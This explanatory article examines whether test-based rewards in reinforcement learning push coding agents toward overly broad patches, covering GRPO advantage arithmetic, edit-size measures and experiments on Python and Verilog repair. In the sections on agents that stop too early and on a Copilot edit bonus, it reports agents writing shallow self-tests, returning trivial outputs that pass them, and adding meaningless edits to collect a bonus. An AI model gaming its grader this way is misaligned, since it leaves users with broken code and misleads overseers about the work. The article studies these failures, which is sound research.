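# Test-based rewards and overly broad code changes by coding agents trained with reinforcement learning

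## What does a test-based reward measure, and what does it ignore?

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code in a software project. It then submits a patch, which is the set of lines it has added, deleted or altered. Companies and research groups often improve these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic score, the reward, determines which attempts become more likely in future. For software, the score usually comes from running tests. A test-based reward depends only on whether the code passes them, so a patch of two lines and a patch of two hundred receive the same reward if both pass. Researchers call it over-editing when a model changes more code than a correct solution requires. Since 2025, a fast-growing literature has examined whether test-based rewards encourage over-editing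 and what a better reward would look like.

Most controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the reward and hold the rest of the training fixed, use small models that repair single functions. For whole repositories, researchers have mostly measured the patches that already trained agents produce. These measurements show how large the patches are, but not which part of the training caused their size.

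### One training step

Suppose a web shop has this function for adding up a basket, and a customer reports that every total comes out negative.

```python
def basket_total(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total -= p
    return total
```

The shop's own programmers fixed the bug by changing `-=` to `+=`. Their fix is called the developer patch, and other solutions are judged against it. A training task based on this bug needs the bug report (the "issue"), a copy of the repository from before the fix, and two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it. For example, a basket with prices 3 and 4 must total 7. Pass-to-pass tests, such as one checking that an empty basket totals 0, pass both before and after. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of large models, describes checking both sets with and without the reference patch,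 and requiring the same outcome in eight reruns.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a complete training loop with a test-based reward. The agent starts with the text of an issue and a sandboxed copy of the repository. It can run shell commands, search, replace a range of lines in a file, and submit, which ends the attempt. It receives no reward before submission. The test harness, the software that applies the patch and runs the tests, then returns a reward of 1 if the patch passes the suite and 0 if it does not. (The agent harness is separate software that gives the model its tools.) Reinforcement learning raised the model's Pass@1, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt, from about 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks drawn from real GitHub issues.

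During an attempt, the agent can normally run the tests already in the repository, but not the ones written for the fix. Under the SWE-bench protocol, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), the harness adds the grading tests only after the agent stops, and some harnesses also restore any test files the agent edited.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the all-or-nothing version of this reward the "standard recipe" for training software agents. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces real test runs with a model that predicts their results, and instructs that model to apply the same rule, with a reward of 1 if all tests in both sets pass and 0 if any fail. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and found that test execution is the main reward for resolving repository issues, in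 systems such as SWE-Gym and SWE-Swiss.

Some systems use a reward other than a plain 1 or 0 for passing the tests. SWE-RL, one of the systems in the survey, rewards similarity to a reference solution instead of running tests. *BoostAPR* (2026) gives partial credit for the share of tests passed and subtracts a capped penalty that grows with the size of the edit. Golubev and colleagues keep the 1 or 0 but subtract a penalty that grows linearly once the agent exceeds a set number of steps. An agent can write a new 300-line file in one step, so this penalty does not directly limit the size of the patch. They kept only tasks that modify at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines, but the reward does not hold the agent to those limits.

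### From the reward to a learning signal

A reward of 1 says little by itself, since the task may have been easy. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind much of this training, therefore samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. For each attempt *i* it computes an advantage:

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

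Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Golubev and colleagues explain that the same advantage applies to every token (a word or a fragment of a word or code) that the model produced in the attempt. They sample ten attempts per task, and Xiaomi samples 16. Four are enough to show the arithmetic on the basket bug.

| Attempt | Change | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass test | Reward | Advantage |
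|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `-=` becomes `+=` | passes | passes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | The same, plus two lines that return 0 if there is no basket at all | passes | passes | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | `total -= p` becomes `total = p` | fails | passes | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | A rewrite of the whole function that raises an error on an empty basket | passes | fails | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Variants of the method scale advantages differently. For example, Xu and colleagues by default subtract the mean reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and do not divide by the standard deviation, which here gives +0.67 and −0.67. In all of these variants, equal rewards produce equal advantages, so attempts 1 and 2 receive the same reinforcement.

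If all four attempts had passed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model would learn nothing from the group, even if one patch were a hundred times longer than another. Golubev and colleagues drop samples with zero advantage, and Xiaomi filters out groups in which all attempts pass or all fail. Groups without any signal are common. In Xu and colleagues' runs with the binary reward, only 47.9% of groups on average contained any. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), puts the strongest signal near a pass rate of 50%, where a group contains the most pairs of one success and one failure.

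### What the reward leaves out

Xu and colleagues write the binary reward as a product of test results:

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

Each o is 1 if the patch passes that test and 0 if it fails. The patch affects the reward only through these results. The formula does not include the number of changed lines or files, so the reward is scope-blind. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives a real example in a single function. The bug was an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the task's five tests, so a test-based reward would give each of them a 1.

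The reward also ignores behaviour that no test covers. The original basket function stops with an error if the program passes it `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. After attempt 2 it returns 0, so a customer whose basket failed to load might check out for nothing. Returning 0 may be a safeguard the shop wants, or it may hide a worse bug. No test tries a missing basket, so the reward is the same either way. Xiaomi acknowledges that the tests in its own training tasks may overlook required behaviour and may also reject valid solutions. Its developers have an auditing agent compare four attempts at each task with the written specification to find passing patches that are wrong and failing patches that are right.

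A test-based reward also ignores the effort of reviewing the patch. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier findings that developers prefer smaller repairs, and that reviewers reject large patches less for their size than for the risk of unnecessary changes, which cause confusion and extra work. A test suite takes about the same time to run on attempt 1 as on attempt 2, but a reviewer has to work out what the two additional lines are for.

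### Pass-to-pass tests as an indirect brake

The pass-to-pass tests do discourage broad edits. Attempt 4 rewrote the function and passed the new test, but it scored 0 because it broke the empty-basket case. A patch that changes more existing code has more chances to break something these tests check, and under the binary rule a single failed test reduces the reward to 0.

How strongly a test-based reward discourages breaking existing behavior depends on how it weights the tests. Xu and colleagues note that pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in most tasks. When they replaced the binary reward with the share of tests passed, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages. The model therefore had an incentive to change as little as possible,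 and training soon collapsed. So a test-based reward can discourage edits altogether, but only by penalizing broken tests, and it doesn't penalize fifty lines of unnecessary changes that break none.

A test-based reward also fails to discourage harmful edits that the tests don't detect. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested detection by planting 1,962 small artificial bugs in code that agents had patched for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The existing regression tests in the relevant test files caught 45.6% of the bugs. The full set of grading tests, which includes the fail-to-pass tests, caught 77.1%, so the other 22.9% would have left the reward at 1. The bugs were all near the fix, where the grading tests concentrate, so the tests may well catch a smaller share of bugs elsewhere in the project.

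Goel and colleagues also studied blocks of code that they could remove from a patch without failing any grading test. They had a language model write short scripts that called the affected code with and without the block. The behaviour differed in 89% of 3,559 cases, for example because the block raised or suppressed an error on some nearby input. On a subset of 388 cases, a second model put the share at 81% and the first put it at 89%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even at 81%, most of these blocks have some effect on the program. Both measurements come from evaluation, not training, but the same pass-or-fail rule applies in both settings.

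### How to measure the size of an edit

If the reward contains no measure of size, researchers have to bring their own. They use several, and the results are not interchangeable. The basket bug shows why. Attempt 2 looks like this:

```python
def basket_total(prices):
    if prices is None:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total
```

The simplest measure is the number of changed lines relative to the developer patch. A diff, the usual line-by-line display of a patch, shows an altered line as one deletion and one addition, so the developer patch has two changed lines and attempt 2 has four, a ratio of 2. Goel and colleagues report this ratio, while Luo and colleagues report the percentage above the developer patch, here +100%. The ratio depends on which files one counts. Agents often add tests, and the median ratio in Goel and colleagues' data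 falls by more than half when they leave out test files.

Normalised token edit distance is a finer measure. It is the smallest number of tokens (here names, keywords, operators and punctuation marks) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version of a function into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. The developer patch replaces one of the 13 tokens in the basket function's body, so its distance from the original is 1/13, or 0.08. Attempt 2 replaces one token and inserts seven, which makes the body 20 tokens long, so its distance is 8/20, or 0.40.

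Zhu and colleagues, who reported the 60-line repair, base their main measure, excess edit distance, on this. It is the distance from the original to the model's version, minus the distance from the original to the known minimal fix. For attempt 2 that is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32, and for the minimal fix it is 0. The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, and in 94.8% of the decided cases the majority found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. However, a high excess does not always mean that a repair contains unnecessary edits. In a separate audit of 100 high-excess repairs, about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

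Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, prefer to count whole lines, because developers review code line by line and because replacing `a = b` with `a = c` changes one token in three but the entire meaning of the statement. Their edit cost is the smallest number of lines to insert, delete or replace, divided by the number of lines in the original. The basket function has five lines, so the minimal fix has an edit cost of 1/5 = 0.2, and attempt 2, which replaces one line and adds two, has an edit cost of 3/5 = 0.6.

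From this they derive fix_p@k, which joins correctness and size in a single score. A repair counts only if it passes the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the minimal fix. Attempt 2 costs three times the minimum, so it fails the standard at *p* = 1, 1.5 or 2, the values Ke and colleagues report, and would count only from *p* = 3. The *k* has the same role as in Pass@k: the score estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts counts. If *c* of *n* sampled attempts count, the estimate is

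fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For *k* = 1 this is simply *c*/*n*. Of the four attempts above, two pass the tests and one of those is minimal, so Pass@1 is 0.5 and fix_1@1 is 0.25. With two tries, fix_1@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

| Measure | Developer patch | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 2 | 4 |
| Changed lines relative to the developer patch | 1 | 2 |
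| Normalised token edit distance | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0.32 |
| Edit cost per line of the original | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Smallest *p* at which the repair counts | 1 | 3 |

The same patch is twice the size of the developer's by one count and three times by another, only because a diff lists an altered line twice. Excess edit distance also depends on the length of the function. If the basket function had been ten times as long, with 130 tokens, the same two-line guard would have produced a distance of about 0.05 instead of 0.32. Ke and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their ratio, which is the same for changing one line of three as for changing ten lines of thirty, although the second is arguably more work for a maintainer. Both groups also strip comments and formatting before they measure, so forty lines of new comments would not change their scores but would add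 forty to a plain line count.

The measures also require different information. Edit cost requires only the original code and the repair. Excess edit distance and fix_p@k require a minimal fix, which researchers can supply for a single function by introducing the bug themselves. An issue in a real repository comes with a developer's patch instead, which can serve as a reference but not as a minimal fix. Goel and colleagues measured necessity precision, the share of a patch's separate blocks that are needed to pass the tests, and found that developers' patches also contain blocks that aren't needed.

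## Why would a reward that ignores scope favour broad edits?

A reward that ignores scope gives no extra credit for a larger patch, but a model trained on it might still make broad edits for two reasons. First, the reward does nothing to correct a model that already makes them, which follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. Second, if broad edits pass the tests more often than local ones, training makes them more common. The evidence on whether they do pass more often is mixed.

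### Indifference

A model that starts training with a habit of rewriting whole functions gets no correction on the tasks it always solves, because a group in which every attempt passes provides no signal. Groups with some failures do not correct the habit either because, as *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out, the test reward is the same for every passing attempt.

Some models clearly have a habit of making broad edits. Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, programs with one faulty line each. Before they trained it, the model changed an average of 15.3 lines per program. Its developers may already have used test-based rewards, so we can't tell from this result where the habit came from.

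A reward that ignores scope is not enough to predict that edits will grow steadily broader. Training reinforces an unnecessary check in a passing patch as much as the line that fixes the bug, but it discourages the same check in a failing patch. If the check doesn't affect whether patches pass, these effects cancel out on average, and the habit of adding it persists or drifts at random.

Research on genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection, supports a stronger claim. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) studied how programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail grow longer as they evolve. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* attributes this growth mainly to how fitness is distributed among possible programs, and concludes that without some bias, growth is generally inherent in any search over solutions of variable length. The intuition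 is that far more long programs than short ones do the same job, so a search that ignores length mostly finds long ones. A language model does not sample programs so evenly, because it has learned from human code what a typical function or fix looks like, so this research gives a reason to expect growth but does not prove that it will happen.

### Active favour

Suppose an agent makes a group of 20 attempts at a task, 10 of them local fixes and 10 broad rewrites with fallbacks (extra code for cases the main code does not handle). A local fix passes the hidden tests with probability 0.5, and a rewrite passes with probability 0.7. If the results match these rates exactly, 5 local fixes and 7 rewrites pass. The mean reward is 12/20 = 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ +0.82, and each failing attempt has an advantage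 of (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ −1.22.

| Kind of attempt | Passing (+0.82 each) | Failing (−1.22 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fix | 5 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Broad rewrite | 7 | 3 | +0.20 |

Training on this group makes rewrites more likely, although the reward contains no term for size. A local fix that passes still gets +0.82, so rewrites are favoured only because they pass more often. In a group with five attempts of each kind, local fixes do better about 16% of the time and tie about 20% of the time, so the preference for rewrites emerges only over many groups.

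The training pressure against local fixes increases as they become rarer. Once 90% of attempts are rewrites, the mean reward is 0.68 and the remaining local fixes have an average advantage of −0.39. If the model later improves until both kinds of edit always pass, all advantages fall to zero and training no longer favours either kind. The model could therefore, in principle, keep a habit of making broad edits even if they were more successful only early in training.

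Training favours broad edits here because they pass more often than local fixes. If both passed equally often, their average advantages would be zero. If local fixes passed more often, training would favour them instead. A large enough penalty on edit size would also make training favour local fixes.

Models learn to make more edits when rewarded for doing so. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a trial of a bonus for responses that contained several separate edits. The developers wanted more good multi-part edits, but the model learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, and they concluded that such bonuses should be removed. Their reward favoured a higher number of edits directly, whereas a test-based reward could do so only if the extra edits raised the pass rate.

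### Why a broad edit might pass more often

An agent cannot see the grading tests, so it has to infer what they check from the issue, which may not specify it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes training tasks whose instructions are only a few words long or refer to private Slack discussions. It also describes tasks whose tests check something unrelated to the instructions or require output that contains a typo.

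In such cases, a broad edit can serve as a hedge. Suppose a customer of the web shop reports only that "some baskets" produce an error. The cause could be prices stored as text or missing prices, and the hidden tests are equally likely to check either. A local fix for only one of these causes will pass half the time. A rewrite that handles both fails only if it breaks an existing test. If that happens 30% of the time, the rewrite passes 70% of the time, as in the example above.

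Hedging works only when the possible readings are compatible. If one reading requires a total of 0 for a missing basket and another requires an error, no patch can satisfy both. Clearer tasks should also make hedging less useful. The Qwen Team found that filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests improved scores on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same, but the team did not report the effect on patch size.

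Rewriting a function may also be easier than finding its fault. A model that has seen many versions of a standard function can write it again from the description without knowing which line is wrong. Ke and colleagues, who trained models on short programming problems, observed that a model rewarded only for correctness makes large changes to "hit" a correct solution instead of locating the error. Small models do find it hard to locate faulty lines. Zhan and colleagues searched models' written reasoning for these lines and found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model quoted all of them in only 36% of tasks, and the 9-billion-parameter model in 43%. All eight models they examined repaired more of the faults in tasks where they had quoted every faulty line. Rewriting should have less of an advantage in a large repository, where a function depends on project-specific code that the model has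 not memorised.

Finally, extra checks and fallbacks seldom cause a test to fail. In the earlier example, the check for a missing basket would do so only if a test required an error for that input. Most of the removable blocks that Goel and colleagues tested also change the program's behaviour without causing a grading test to fail. So a fallback may help slightly more often than it hurts, even if it rarely helps.

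Goel and colleagues also traced when agents wrote the unneeded code. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks in patches for SWE-bench Verified, only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring the repository, reproducing the bug or probing the code, while 83% came from steps in which it was writing the fix. This fits hedging and rewriting better than it fits leftover debugging code. However, the agents were already trained, and the data do not show whether their rewards caused the pattern.

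### Do broad edits actually pass more often?

Across tasks, larger patches fail more often. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a report on a repair agent that uses open-weight models, found that the agent solved 81.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when its patch changed one to four lines, but 41.7% when it changed more than 100. This gap does not by itself rule out a reward that actively favours broad edits, because harder tasks tend to require more code and also fail more often. Patch size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success once the analysis adjusted for two outside estimates of task difficulty, running time and the number of model calls.

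A patch can also grow because the agent's attempts keep failing. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, found that failed patches were longer than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.6. For Codex 5.3, the median was 758 changed lines in failed patches and 485 in successful ones. Codex 5.3 also made a median of 13 edits in failed runs and 5 in successful ones, which suggests that some of the extra code came from repeated attempts to fix a solution that wasn't working.

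GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which avoids the problem of task difficulty. Evidence on whether it favours broad edits must make the same kind of comparison. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task from each of two untrained Qwen models and measured the correlation between small edits and passing. It averaged 0.13 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the 9-billion-parameter one. Smaller edits were therefore slightly more likely to pass, whereas larger edits would have to pass more often for the reward to actively favour them. The correlation was weak, accounting for only about 2% of the variation. Yet edits still grew when the researchers trained the smaller model on test results alone.

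These findings are compatible, but they rule out the simplest way the reward could actively favour broad edits, which is that larger edits pass more often from the start. However, the correlation describes the models before this training and may change as they improve. A few very large failed rewrites could also hide an advantage for moderately broad edits. The tasks were also single-line bugs in short programs with a written specification, where hedging helps little.

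For whole repositories, Goel and colleagues compared models instead of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, they found no clear relationship between how many tasks a model solves and how much of its code is needed (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly add features, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to write a larger share of unneeded code. We would expect this if the reward actively favoured broad edits on open-ended tasks. But the models differ in much more than their rewards, and stronger ones may write more thorough code than the tests require.

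The reward should stop actively favouring broad edits wherever they are likely to break something the tests check. In the example with two possible causes, suppose the shop has denser regression tests and the rewrite fails one of them 60% of the time instead of 30%. Its pass rate drops to 0.4, and the average advantages become +0.10 for local fixes and −0.10 for rewrites. The same can happen without denser tests if the model makes more mistakes per line. The extra effort a broad edit takes can also lower its reward. If a long attempt runs out of time or tokens before the agent submits, it scores 0, and a penalty for extra steps like that of Golubev and colleagues can reduce the reward for a sprawling attempt even when the patch passes.

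### Agents that stop too early

Some agents trained with similar graders do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guess in their reasoning which tests the evaluation will run. They write a couple of easy tests and end the attempt once these pass, leaving edge cases unhandled and sometimes the main requirement unmet. Fu distinguishes this from ordinary reward hacking because the agents do not tamper with tests or hardcode expected answers.

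Fu illustrates the problem with an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project. An agent has to write its own tests before it writes the code. It learns to check only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The function passes the agent's test but fails most of the hidden tests.

Whether an agent does too much or too little may depend on what it has learned to expect from the grader. Extra handling is worth the effort if hidden tests usually cover many cases, but if they are usually shallow, the agent gains nothing by continuing after the obvious case works. Fu reports that the problem of stopping too early tends to get worse as models become more capable, and that forcing the agent to continue helps a lot. This is a practitioner's observation, with no figures or controlled comparison of rewards.

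Stopping early does not necessarily produce a small patch. Goel and colleagues took 3,031 successful attempts in which the agent had continued editing after its own tests first passed, and rewound each patch to that moment. The earlier versions still passed the grading tests in 97.3% of cases, but contained only 2% fewer blocks of code. The share of needed code went from 0.700 to 0.710. Most of the unneeded code was already present when the agent's tests first passed, so an agent could stop before meeting the requirement and still leave unnecessary changes behind.

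### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered the same problem in the 2010s with automatic program repair tools. GenProg, one of the best known, used genetic programming: it deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the program, favoured variants that passed more tests, and repeated this until a variant passed every test.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two program-repair tools, GenProg and the simpler TrpAutoRepair, on buggy programs written by students in an introductory course. They gave the tools one set of tests and judged the patches with another. The median patch from each tool passed every test the tool had been given but only 75% of the independent ones. In one case, GenProg repaired a function that returns the middle value of three numbers. The original passed six of the instructor's seven tests,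 but the repaired version passed only five, because GenProg had worked from a different set of tests, all of which the repaired version passed. The tools produced better patches when they were given tests with better coverage.

Smaller patches were not more reliable in this experiment. TrpAutoRepair makes only one edit, yet its patches also failed many independent tests. GenProg's last step trims unnecessary changes from its patches. When Smith and colleagues turned this step off, the patches did no worse on the independent tests.

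*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that the patch generator GenProg correctly fixed only 2 of 105 defects in an established benchmark. Of its 110 patches that passed all the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. The researchers then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3.

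In these experiments, a criterion based only on tests favoured patches that were too small. The developers' own fixes were more complex because the defects required it. Patch size depended on the repair tool as well as the tests. GenProg could easily delete code, and the deletions passed because the tests barely covered the deleted features. A language model can write a new function as easily as it can delete a line, so a similar criterion may favour rewrites instead.

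Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015) made simplicity part of the search for a repair in *DirectFix*. They noted that earlier tools stopped at the first repair that worked, however complex it was. DirectFix translates the program and its tests into a logical formula. The formula's mandatory conditions require the program to produce the output the tests expect, and its optional conditions preserve the program's original structure. A solver then satisfies all the mandatory conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can, which yields the repair that changes the least.

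The researchers compared DirectFix with SemFix, a similar tool that does not look for the simplest repair, on 44 bugs that both could fix. They measured each repair's size by counting the syntax elements it added or removed.

| | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 2.31 | 6.36 |
| Repairs equivalent to the correct version | 53% | 17% |
| Repairs that caused errors in other tests | 31% | 54% |

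Smith and colleagues found no benefit from trimming patches, but the simpler repairs in this comparison were also safer. One possible explanation is that trimming removes surplus code but keeps the same repair, while a search for the simplest repair can choose a different one. DirectFix and SemFix also differ in how they locate bugs, so simplicity may not explain the whole improvement. DirectFix was also slower, averaging 3 minutes and 20 seconds per repair on one set of programs, compared with 9 seconds for SemFix. Most of the test programs needed only small changes, and Mechtaev and colleagues warn that DirectFix would run out of time before repairing a bug that needs a larger one.

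## Does training on test results alone make edits larger?

In experiments on single functions, training a model on test results alone has usually made its edits larger. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for agents that work in whole repositories, so the direct evidence comes from small models and short programs.

### Training on Python and Verilog repairs

Ke and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (with about 3 and 7 billion parameters), to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. To create the buggy programs, they had the model itself plant subtle bugs in correct solutions to 2,869 Python tasks and 3,033 Verilog tasks. They kept four of the 32 buggy variants of each solution, chosen to differ as much as possible, then discarded any that still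 passed all the tests. This left 10,242 buggy programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog.

During training, the model received a problem description and a buggy program, and wrote out the whole program again with its corrections. It made eight attempts at each task, and GRPO reinforced the correct ones. The prompt included an instruction to write code that solves the problem, but no instruction to preserve the existing code.

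Correctness and edit cost rose together. The edit cost at one point exceeded 0.6, the equivalent of 12 changed lines in a 20-line program.

Ke and colleagues then tested the models on 164 Python functions with bugs planted by people and 352 Verilog programs with bugs planted by language models, sampling 20 attempts per task. The table gives Pass@1, the share of attempts that pass, and fix_1@1, the share that pass and change no more lines than the reference fix. Dividing fix_1@1 by Pass@1 gives the share of passing repairs that are minimal in this sense. For the 7B model on Verilog before training, it is 36.70 / 57.36, or 64%.

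| Model and language | Pass@1, before → after | fix_1@1, before → after | Minimal share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.78% → 80.52% | 33.72% → 34.27% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.28% → 89.82% | 60.67% → 47.44% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.91% → 47.90% | 34.08% → 18.55% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36% → 68.37% | 36.70% → 8.49% | 64% → 12% |

The share of minimal repairs fell in all four cases, most of all for the 7B model on Verilog. Most of that model's larger repairs were well above the minimal size. The share of its passing repairs that changed at most twice as many lines as the reference fix fell from 85% before training to 35% after.

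### Did the models change how they repair?

The share of passing repairs that are minimal can fall even if none of a model's old repairs have grown. This would happen if the model kept making the same minimal repairs and also learned to solve harder tasks, but only by rewriting the program. The 3B model's results on Python seem at first to fit this pattern. Its Pass@1 rose by 27 points and its fix_1@1 by half a point, so nearly all the additional passing repairs were larger than the reference fix.

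In the other three cases, fix_1@1 itself fell. These models made fewer minimal repairs than before training, which newly solved tasks cannot explain.

The scores for ten attempts are evidence against the innocent explanation in all four cases. Pass@10, the estimated chance that at least one of ten attempts passes, changed by less than two points in each, so the trained models could solve about as many tasks as before. But the chance that at least one of the ten was both correct and minimal fell by between 15 and 44 points. It fell from 54.31% to 10.21% for the 7B model on Verilog, and from 60.93% to 41.66% for the 3B model on Python.

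That last drop occurred even though fix_1@1 hardly changed, because the 3B model's attempts at a given function became much more alike after training. Before training, the model would often repair the same function minimally in one attempt and extensively in the next, so ten attempts were far more likely than one to include a minimal repair. Afterward, it made minimal repairs about as often overall, but on fewer functions.

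The size of the effect depends on whether edits are measured in lines or tokens. When Ke and colleagues recalculated the 7B model's Verilog scores using tokens, fix_1@1 fell from 43.49% to 16.34%. With twice the reference edit allowed, the score fell from 49.69% to 38.42%, much less than the drop from 48.98% to 23.85% when they counted lines. Many of the larger repairs therefore touched a lot of lines but changed only part of each.

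A separate test, of generation speed, also showed that the trained models copied less of the program they had been asked to fix. Some software speeds up code editing by guessing that the next tokens will be copied from the original program, so that the model only has to confirm them. This works well if the model preserves most of the code. In Ke and colleagues' test on Verilog, the model accepted 50% of the guessed tokens before training and 26% afterwards, and it generated text 35% more slowly. On Python, acceptance fell from 58% to 48% and speed fell by 5%.

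### Was the reward responsible?

Comparing a model before and after training cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training examples. Ke and colleagues also trained each model with the same examples, number of steps and settings, but added a penalty on edit size. Each model's minimal repairs then became more common instead of rarer, so the examples alone don't explain the growth in edit size.

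Ke and colleagues do not report separate pass rates for large and small edits to the same program, so it is unclear whether the reward favoured large edits or only allowed edit size to drift. Drift alone should make edits larger in some runs and smaller in others, but the share of minimal edits fell in all four runs. These runs are weaker evidence against drift than four independent trials would be, because they used models from one family and only two sets of training tasks.

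Edits also grew when Zhan and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model, so the growth is less likely to be specific to Ke and colleagues' setup.

### Rewriting in a language the model had not practised

Ke and colleagues also tested models on the language they had not been trained to repair. After one model (apparently the 7B, judging by its starting scores) was trained on Python, its Pass@1 on Verilog fell from 57.12% to 48.81%, and its fix_1@1 fell from 36.38% to 10.88%. The share of its passing repairs that were minimal fell from 64% to 22%.

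The model had received no reward for rewriting Verilog, yet it rewrote more Verilog code and solved fewer tasks. Memorised Python solutions would not produce this result. It seems more likely that training on Python strengthened a general tendency to write programs from scratch, which hurt performance in Verilog because the model's own code was less reliable there. Ke and colleagues conclude that optimising for correctness alone does not teach a model to locate bugs in a way that generalises.

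One of their examples shows how a rewrite can go wrong. The task is to convert a number written as text to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy function strips trailing zeros and treats numbers ending in .5 separately, but it rounds positive halves down and negative halves up. Swapping the two rounding functions, a two-line change, fixes the bug.

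The model trained only on correctness discarded all of this and wrote a function about half as long. This function first checks whether the number is exactly 0.5 above the integer below it, and if so rounds up. This is right for 14.5, but −14.5 is also 0.5 above the integer below it, −15, so the function wrongly returns −14. A second check, meant to round other halves down, never takes effect because every half meets the first condition.

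This repair is wrong and would have earned a reward of 0 on a test with a negative half, so it is an example of a broad edit that the tests should discourage. The program also became shorter even though almost every line changed, which shows why the length of the finished program is a poor measure of over-editing.

### An ablation without a starting point

Zhu and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 4,141 Python programs in which they had planted one to ten bugs. They then tested it on kinds of bugs absent from training, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. Their main reward penalizes excess edits, but they also trained a version of the model with a reward for correctness alone. That version had a Pass@1 of 0.735 and a mean excess edit distance of 0.189 on its passing repairs, compared with 0.050 for the model trained with the penalty.

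An excess of 0.189 is large for bugs that take a token or two to fix. We would need the untrained model's score on the same test to know whether training increased the excess. Zhu and colleagues report a score for the untrained model only in another experiment, where every program contained exactly one bug. In that experiment, the untrained model had a Pass@1 of 0.745 and an excess of 0.089.

The two figures come from tests too different to show that training on correctness doubled the excess. Zhu and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment with three other training methods that left a measurable excess, and in each case the excess was about 1.75 to 7 times as high in the main version. If the untrained model's excess differed by even the smallest of these factors, it would have been about 0.16 on the main test, not far below 0.189. This estimate is crude, because those methods also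 used different training examples in the two versions. Still, the change of test could account for most of the apparent doubling.

The ablation therefore shows that edits stay large after training on correctness alone, but not that this training makes them larger. The correctness-only run also had the lowest Pass@1 of the four reward designs that Zhu and colleagues compared, so the training may have changed little about the model.

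### From single functions to repositories

Rewriting was unusually easy in these experiments. The models had to write out the whole program anyway, so a complete rewrite took about as much text as a one-line fix. An agent that edits a file by replacing a range of lines has to write more text to make a larger change. Ke and colleagues' Python training tasks also came from LeetCode, a site of practice problems with many published solutions, some of which the models may have memorised.

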